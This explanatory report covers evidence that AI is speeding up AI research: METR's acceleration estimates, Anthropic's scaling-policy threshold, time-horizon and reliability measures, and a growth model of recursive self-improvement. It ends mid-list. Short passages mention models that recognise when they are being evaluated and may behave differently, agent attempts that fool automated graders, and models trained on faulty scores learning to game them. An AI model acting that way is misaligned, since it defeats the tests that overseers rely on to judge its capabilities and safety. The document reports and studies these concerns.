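METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It reached this estimate partly by looking for other causes. Its staff saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and error) and the compute used in each, and they are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. They also had staffing data, employee surveys and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI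 speeds up its work. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so the 80% applies only to the recent pace. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that people made the advances behind Mythos Preview.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, based on METR's figures of a twofold total speed-up and an 80% share for AI. One way to get this result is to divide the doubling between AI and everything else in proportion to their shares, which makes AI's part $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. If AI's share were 50%, its part would be 1.4x. With an 80% share, its part would be 1.2x if the total speed-up were 1.3x, and 2.4x if the total were 3x.

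A rival explanation is that the speed-up came from a change in how laboratories train their models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out after METR's assessment that the industry's best ECI scores had already begun rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That earlier speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025, so each company's pace has doubled once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

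This explanation fits METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. The timing fits less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation requires that the company scaled up that kind of training only months later. If the explanation is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay about where it is. If AI assistance is the main cause instead, OpenAI should be speeding up a second time, because its researchers also rely heavily on agents. OpenAI now tracks an "OpenAI ECI" as one of its research outputs, and a second speedup in that measure would count against nostalgebraist's explanation.

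The two separate bends also make it less likely that the apparent speed-up comes from a stretched scale. If the same improvement earned more index points near the top, every company's progress would appear to speed up on reaching the same score. But OpenAI's bend came at much lower scores than Anthropic's, and nostalgebraist finds only one bend for each company.

OpenAI's earlier doubling may also help explain METR's 1.4x. If the whole industry's pace had doubled six months into METR's 19-month reference period, the average over that period would be 1.7 times the older pace. Progress 1.4 times as fast as that average would be only about 1.2 times as fast as the industry was moving just before October 2025. The estimate depends almost as much on the choice of reference period as on the choice of models.

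Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that some of the acceleration came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. But he argues that this should not reassure anyone who expects a slow transition. If AI did not supply the extra research effort, each unit of effort must be producing more progress than forecasters assumed. That would also strengthen a feedback loop once AI does supply the effort.

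Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that it had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz thinks the public argument is only the part METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to put it together. Publishing everything therefore might not settle the question.

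An outsider can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models have been gaining index points faster since late 2025, because Epoch's public index also shows a bend. The evidence that the acceleration has continued in unreleased models comes from scores that only Anthropic and METR have examined in detail. The estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI depends largely on METR's judgement. None of this evidence establishes that other laboratories have sped up as much.

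### When the estimate becomes a threshold

These uncertainties matter in practice because Anthropic has included an acceleration factor in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing risks from more capable models. Cotra summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

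Progress could speed up substantially well before AI can do all of the research. A threshold on full automation would miss this danger, which a threshold on the pace of progress covers. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but the private version added that "it seems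 plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The estimate is only 1.5% below 2, while METR's later confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about an even chance that the true rate is above 2. The public statement that the factor had not reached 2 was defensible as a best guess, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

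Anthropic wrote in its November 2 securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR itself said only that this was plausible for the July models.

The disagreement is partly about wording. Anthropic's August sentence was about how much AI was speeding up research, but the policy's first condition is about the overall pace, whatever the cause. If research sped up 2x overall and AI accounted for 1.7x of that, Anthropic could truthfully say that AI had not doubled its pace and still meet the first condition. The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so it can be applied without settling whether AI's share is 50% or 80%.

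The baseline is also open to dispute. METR compared the recent slope with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's average was 15 points a year and its fastest sustained rate was 18, a current rate of 29 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the policy's baseline. The threshold is also met if the company expects a doubled pace, so a forecast could be enough to cross it before any index showed a doubling.

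### Discoveries as a check on benchmarks

Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this makes them a poor guide to real work, and that usage data from OpenAI and Google show much slower improvement than forecasts built on benchmarks. METR similarly found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

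*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a METR study published in August, uses public time series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. Such series have some advantages over an index. They extend back to before AI could help, which provides a baseline, and a model can't do well by having seen the answer in training, because the answer did not yet exist.

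Counts of discoveries are also hard to interpret, partly because the numbers are small. If a field averages four notable results a year, it would produce eight or more in about one year out of twenty by chance alone. If AI doubled the average to eight, the field would still produce six or fewer in nearly a third of years. Combining many fields reduces the noise but requires a decision about how to weight different kinds of results, such as security flaws and theorems.

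A count can also rise because people are trying harder. If companies spend ten times as much searching for security flaws and find twice as many, the rate of discovery has doubled while the yield per dollar has fallen by 80%. Old software contains flaws that nobody has looked for, so the first capable agents may produce a surge of discoveries that ends once they have found the easy ones. That surge could look like a permanently faster rate on a graph, just as Mythos Preview could look like a new slope.

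Faster discovery in mathematics or security would not show that AI research had sped up. METR has studied more closely related evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, published in April 2026, classifies the contributions by whether humans or AI agents made them. This gives more direct evidence about AI's role than a capability index can, because each improvement has an identifiable contributor. But contestants can test an idea in minutes on a few chips, so agents could set many records there and still make little difference to research that depends on training runs lasting months.

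## Measuring task length and reliability

A point on a capability index has no everyday meaning, so METR's time horizon instead uses the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. This means GPT-4 has roughly an even chance of completing a software task that takes a professional 4 minutes.

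### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. It usually gets about four attempts at each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours.) For 29% of the 228 tasks it used for most of 2026, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

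METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. A model gets the same instructions as the people and attempts each task six times. A program decides whether each attempt succeeded, and staff look for attempts that fooled the program. METR then fits a logistic curve, which assumes that success falls smoothly as the logarithm of task length rises:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

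Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks 2 hours 17 minutes long and an 80% chance on 25-minute tasks, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through those two points gives an 86% chance of success on 15-minute tasks and 26% on 8-hour tasks.

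METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of continuous human labour that a model can replace half the time. This is different from how long the model can work unattended, since it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR times people who are new to the task, so a 2-hour task is one that would take a freelancer or new hire 2 hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. A long task has to be a single piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks.

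Task length is a good proxy for difficulty overall, but not at every length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was from which models solved it. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's published horizons still match the models' estimated ability almost exactly, once the two are on the same scale. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could again barely rise with task length, or it could rise steeply, and extrapolating the current trend would not reveal this.

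### How fast horizons are growing

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. With a doubling time of $d$ months, horizons grow by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ per year. The table also shows how long horizons would take to grow from 27 hours to a working month or a working year if the doubling time stayed the same.

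| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to reach 160 hours | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 18 months | 43 months |
| 4 months | 8x | 10 months | 25 months |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 9 months | 22 months |
| 3 months | 16x | 8 months | 19 months |

In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 4 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and 3 months for those released in 2025 alone. The November figure lies between the two. Horizons seem to have started growing faster around 2024 and kept roughly the same pace since, which fits a single speed-up better than self-sustaining acceleration.

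The evidence is weak, however. METR's figures cover public models, but much of the evidence that Anthropic has sped up comes from unreleased ones. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that four curves fit METR's results equally well but lead to very different forecasts. Horizons reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 with steady exponential growth, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 with one form of accelerating growth.

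The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the trend, but an error that grows with task length would. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

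Forecasts based only on the latest model can change a lot. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

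### Reliability

A model that fails half the time is little use for work that nobody will check. The curve can also give the task length at which a model reaches a higher success rate $p$, using a formula in a note by METR (2026):

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is over two hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 29 seconds. But the formula is very sensitive to small changes in the curve. One example is a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, like Opus 4.6, and four possible values for its 80% horizon.

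| 80% horizon | 99% horizon on the same curve |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 44 seconds |
| 2 hours | 1 minute 54 seconds |

The formula gives the model in the second row a shorter 99% horizon than GPT-5. This is absurd, because the model's horizon is nearly three times as long as GPT-5's at 80% and more than five times as long at 50%. METR publishes no 99% horizons, because measuring one properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of the short tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

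Another way to think about reliability is to treat a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each step has a 99% chance of success, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time. Cutting the per-step error rate tenfold therefore lets a model do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so a seemingly small gain in reliability can greatly increase task length.

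If errors were equally likely at every step, as the chain model assumes, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes and its 99% horizon about 2 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 fails at short tasks more often than the chain model predicts. Some tasks that don't take people long evidently contain a particular difficulty that GPT-5 can't overcome.

METR finds that the trends in time horizon at 50% and 80% success have been very similar, and expects the same at higher success rates. More recently, reliability may have improved more slowly than average success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 1.5 times that of OpenAI's earlier model o3, but its 80% horizon was only 1.25 times as long. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed a larger gap with Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had jumped while its 80% horizon stayed close to the old trend. One of them suggested that noise had inflated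 the 50% figure, and another pointed out that some METR staff thought so too. The evidence for this lag comes from a few models and from the least certain part of the data.

The 80% figures may be too high. The reanalysis that compared four growth curves argues that METR's method estimates success on a task of typical difficulty for its length. Real tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones pull average success down. The reanalysis estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

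### Reliability in everyday research

Figures from inside AI companies are lower still. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put their 50% horizon for this kind of work at roughly two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

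Naam compares the companies' internal data with horizons extrapolated from capability scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the best model on September 1 was 26.7 hours. The internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated figure was 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam used extrapolated horizons for the companies' own models instead, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

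Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November measurement reaches 27 hours only at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is between a fifth and a tenth of that, it is about three to five hours, which is still 13 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Measured benchmarks seem to overstate reliability in everyday research, but by much less than the largest ratios suggest.

Impossible tasks could explain some of the rest, which is one of the objections Naam answers. Suppose 15% of the requests that staff make can't be fulfilled, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5. If 20% of requests were impossible, no task would be short enough for the model to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon in real work thus depends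 on what people ask for as well as on the model, and it may grow slowly if people give better agents harder problems.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because supervisors expect to check an intern's work and send some of it back.

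### What checking and retries can replace

Reliability matters more when it is harder to tell good work from bad. Suppose a task would take a person 10 hours. An AI attempts it, a person checks the result, and the AI tries again until an attempt passes. The table gives the average human time this process takes.

| Time to check one attempt | AI succeeds 50% of the time | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
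| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1.3 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.8 hours | 3 hours |
| 6 hours | 12 hours | 7.5 hours | 6.1 hours |

When checking takes an hour, even the 50% model saves most of the work, and better reliability adds little. When it takes six hours, the 50% model is worse than no AI, while the 80% model saves a quarter of the time.

The table assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and is inconsistent on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the inconsistent ones, its average is 50%. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would include at least one success 97% of the time. GPT-5's five attempts would include a success on only 66% of the tasks, and more attempts could not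 raise that above 67%. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

Running agents in parallel saves time but has the same limit, and it also requires a way to pick the right result. A majority vote among five copies of GPT-5 would still be right only half the time on those tasks. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but not those that most of the copies make.

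Checking each step works better than repeating the whole task. In the chain of 100 steps with a 99% success rate each, if a test catches nine out of ten errors and the agent then corrects them, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and the chain succeeds 90% of the time. This takes 100 tests and, on average, about one repeated step. Without the tests, the agent would need 2.7 runs of the whole chain on average to succeed once. For a chain of 1,000 steps, it would need about 23,000 runs. A fairly unreliable model can therefore do work that splits into easily tested steps, as much programming does.

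In AI research, another attempt at a task often means paying for more computing power. Rewriting a function costs almost nothing, but five attempts at a $1 million training experiment cost $5 million and use chips that could have tested other ideas. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget. A July 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes* covers ways to compare agents as their performance changes with spending.

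### Checkable and open-ended work

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when results are easy to check. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI has gone from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects similar progress in AI research because it resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. A laboratory mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, which it can test without a theory of why the change works.

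Many advances in AI have also combined existing ideas. Researchers had found attention, the transformer's central mechanism, useful before "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. An AI system with great persistence and knowledge of many neighbouring fields might find such combinations sooner than people do.

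The philosopher Toby Ord writes that AI systems are starting to automate mathematical proof, but that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and settling many conjectures only partly helps them do that, whereas an AI company wants exactly what AI could give it, a long list of tricks that improve training.

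Patel is probably right that the priorities differ, but checking is harder in AI research than the comparison suggests. A computer can conclusively verify a formal proof, but a training trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes a large experiment. For example, the method found by Anthropic's safety agents did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Someone also has to decide what counts as a smarter model, which is itself a research question of the kind Ord has in mind.

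METR has tested something close to this by asking models to design new evaluations of AI and having its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Ord's point within AI research itself. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Two verbal ratings can't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who works with Narayanan, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

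Other evidence supports this. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI found its speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no speed-up, but had too little early data to rule one out.

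Checkability is only part of the explanation. Engineers can test whether inference code runs correctly and how fast, yet OpenAI's agents fail at most complex inference-code tasks. Agents seem to struggle with large systems that have many interacting parts, even when success is easy to recognise.

A forecaster should therefore ask which kind of work limits AI research. If laboratories mainly need more experiments and better code, the 27-hour figure is more relevant. If they mainly need better judgement about which experiments to run, horizons on checkable tasks could keep doubling with much less effect on the pace of research.

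### When tests run out

Measurement is getting harder even on checkable tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228, of which 31 take people 8 hours or longer. By METR's progress report for February, models had almost saturated the larger set. When a model solves nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is longer than most tasks in the set, so the estimate depends on a handful of long ones.

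The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take 13 months, so the measurement can't show whether the model was on trend or many months ahead of it. Small choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. When METR fixed a statistical mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

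Longer tasks would help, but people have to be timed on them first. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. At $300 an hour, that comes to nearly $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. Many of those people will also fail. METR's usual method leaves out failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises time horizons by 28–47%. If people fail more often on longer tasks, this problem will get worse as tasks get longer.

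METR's new tasks extended the measurable range in November, but they also made results harder to compare with earlier ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Once this is normal, the time a person needs for a task can still indicate the task's size, but not how far a model has surpassed people.

The difficulty would be far greater for ASI, because Genewein and colleagues define it by a ten-year comparison with a huge team of experts, which nobody can run. Extending METR's trend doesn't solve the problem. At the present pace, horizons would reach ten years of one person's work, or about 20,000 hours, in under three years. But a model with that horizon would complete checkable tasks of that length only half the time, and the comparison would be with one person rather than a team.

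The evaluation problem is one of the seven frictions on the DeepMind list because it could slow progress as well as prevent observers from seeing it. Developers use tests to decide which changes to keep. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 changes, of which 10 are improvements. A test that recognises 90% of the improvements and wrongly approves 1% of the rest leaves it with nine improvements and about one mistake. A test that approves half of all changes regardless of quality leaves it with five improvements and 45 changes that do nothing or cause harm. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, since a model trained on a faulty score learns to get a high score, even if it does the task badly.

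How much this would slow the transition depends on the work. Formal mathematics avoids the problem because a proof checker is just as reliable for a proof that no human could have found. Results in the real world are also hard to dispute, but a drug trial can take years to produce them. AI judges are fast, though they may share the blind spots of the models they judge. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment in which recent models could increasingly tell alignment evaluations from capability evaluations, often because the setting looked fake. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

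Flattening scores could mean that models have stopped improving or that the tests no longer register the improvement. Harder tasks with reliable answers could help to separate these explanations. For example, if newer models kept solving open mathematical problems that older ones could not, the tests with flat scores would be failing to measure progress, at least in mathematics.

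## Weighing drivers against frictions in a growth model

If AI made researchers ten times as productive while the remaining problems became twenty times as hard, progress would slow down. Economists study these opposing effects with a model Charles Jones published in 1995, in which progress depends on research effort and on how much researchers have already discovered. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the model to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and ask when progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips.

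### The growth equation

Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and let $R$ be the amount of research going into it. In suitable units, software grows at the proportional rate

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and $\beta$ is how fast ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same amount of research produces.

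Research needs both labour $L$ and experiment compute $E$. A common way to combine them is

$$R = L^{\alpha} E^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the labour share. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, ten times as much labour gives 3.2 times as much research.

Now let AI supply all the labour. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the simplest assumption is that $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. If experiment compute stays fixed, the growth rate becomes proportional to

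$$A^{\alpha\lambda - \beta}.$$

Growth accelerates only if $\alpha\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\lambda = 1.4$ and $\beta = 1$, a labour share $\alpha$ of 0.5 makes $\alpha\lambda$ 0.7, so growth fades, while a share of 0.8 makes it 1.12, so growth accelerates. The table shows how much software would improve in each case if it initially grew threefold a year.

| Years | Labour share 0.5 | Labour share 0.71 (the threshold) | Labour share 0.8 |
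|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6x | 3x | 3.2x |
| 3 | 9.9x | 27x | 66x |
| 5 | 26x | 243x | 7,900x |
| 7 | 54x | 2,187x | 1.9 billion |

After a year, the three cases differ by less than the uncertainty in estimates of algorithmic efficiency. In the last column, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after about 7.6 years because the model includes no ceiling on efficiency.

Only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ affects the threshold, so with $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the labour share would still have to be above 0.71. Better software may also make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, in which case AI labour would grow faster than $A$. If it grew as $A^{1.5}$, the first case would give $0.5 \times 1.5 \times 1.4 = 1.05$, and progress would accelerate after all.

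Progress below the threshold can still be very fast if computing power keeps growing. With the same labour share of 0.5, software growth settles at 5.7-fold a year if human labour grows threefold a year and experiment compute fourfold. If AI then takes over the labour and all the new chips go to experiments, growth rises to about 25-fold a year and settles there, which is nearly twice as many doublings a year. This is the single speed-up hypothesis, and it doesn't require a self-sustaining loop.

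### How fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on $\beta$ comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found rising effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes.

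The 18-fold rise in chip research effort, often cited as a reason to expect AI progress to slow down, is less discouraging than it looks. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, research effort doubled about four times, while transistor density doubled some 21 times, or about every two years. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, so $\lambda/\beta$ was about 5. Ideas were getting harder to find, but slowly compared with how much each one improved the product. If chips had been able to do chip research, a labour share above 0.2 would have been enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

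Cunningham and colleagues estimate the same ratio for AI. They show that when growth is steady, $\lambda/\beta$, which they call the return to research, equals the logarithmic growth rate of software divided by that of research input. Staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research input triples every year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, the return is 1. If it grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess with post-training included, the return is 2.1.

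In the simple model, a return of 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, because the labour share would have to exceed 100%. With a return of 2.1, a labour share of 48% would be enough. Uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve is therefore large enough to change the conclusion.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on returns to software research in 2025. A follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for these returns, with a middle value of 1.2. At the bottom of that range, AI research fizzles out even if experiments never run short of chips. At the top, only a severe shortage of experiment compute could prevent acceleration. The middle value is so close to the threshold between these outcomes that it gives little indication of which to expect.

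Older growth rates may also no longer hold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year. If software progress has not sped up as much, the return to research has fallen, and the steady-growth formula no longer applies exactly.

### Compute as a research bottleneck

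The labour share is at least as uncertain. It can be estimated from spending. A laboratory that spends efficiently will hire people and buy chips until the last dollar spent on each is equally useful, and labour's share of its budget then equals $\alpha$. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training AI models. With $\lambda = 1.4$ and $\beta = 1$, a labour share of one third gives 0.47, less than half of what acceleration requires.

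That estimate includes the final training run, which isn't research, and it reflects what laboratories believed about the value of people and chips, which may have been wrong. But other evidence also suggests that research uses a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

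The labour share is also a poor guide to what happens when AI labour becomes extremely abundant. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question in 2025, using data on how four AI laboratories changed their mix of people and chips as relative prices changed, and got two conflicting answers. In their first version, labour and compute were good substitutes, so a laboratory with many more researchers could manage without many more chips. Their second version allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which increases the compute needed for a realistic experiment each year. Labour and compute then appeared to be complements, meaning that neither is much use without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu are also among the nine economists who wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

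If researchers and chips are strict complements, even the fading case above is too optimistic. Suppose a laboratory's staff think of 100 good experiments a week and its chips can run 100. Ten times as many researchers would think of 1,000 experiments, but the chips could still run only 100. Research would not increase, so the effective labour share would fall to zero.

Most real cases probably lie between strict complements and a fixed labour share. The table starts from a labour share of 0.8 and compares a fixed share with moderate complements (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

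| Labour multiplied by | Research with a fixed share | Research with moderate complements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3x | 3.6x |
| 100 | 40x | 4.8x |
| Any amount | No limit | At most 5x |

With moderate complements, the labour share falls as labour grows. It drops below the threshold of 0.71 once labour has grown only 1.6-fold, so growth in the case that previously accelerated without limit now starts to fade almost at once. A forecaster who measured a share of 0.8 today and assumed it would stay there would wrongly predict unlimited acceleration.

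AI could ease the bottleneck by making better use of each chip, for instance by stopping unpromising runs early or choosing more informative experiments. That would act like an increase in $E$. There is little public data on how much compute such measures could save.

### Several feedback loops at once

AI can speed up its own development by doing software research. Better AI also earns money, which pays for chips and data. In April 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a general model of networks in which progress in one area feeds progress in others. Cunningham and colleagues build on this model and restate its main condition.

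The model lists everything that can accumulate: algorithmic efficiency, data, and the chips used for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. A table, or matrix, records how much a 1% increase in each raises the rate at which every other one accumulates. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is a single number that measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops. Acceleration is self-sustaining if this number is greater than 1.

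Two loops that are each too weak to pass the threshold alone can pass it together. In the fading case from before, with a labour share of 0.5, a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of further improvement by 0.7%, which is below the threshold of 1%. A 1% increase in experiment compute also raises that pace by 0.7%. Better software can bring in money for more chips. If each 1% improvement in software raises yearly additions to experiment compute by more than 0.43%, the two loops together pass the threshold, because $0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.43 \approx 1$.

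In the full version of the condition, three channels add up:

- Better algorithms make AI more capable, which speeds up work on algorithms.
- More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data.
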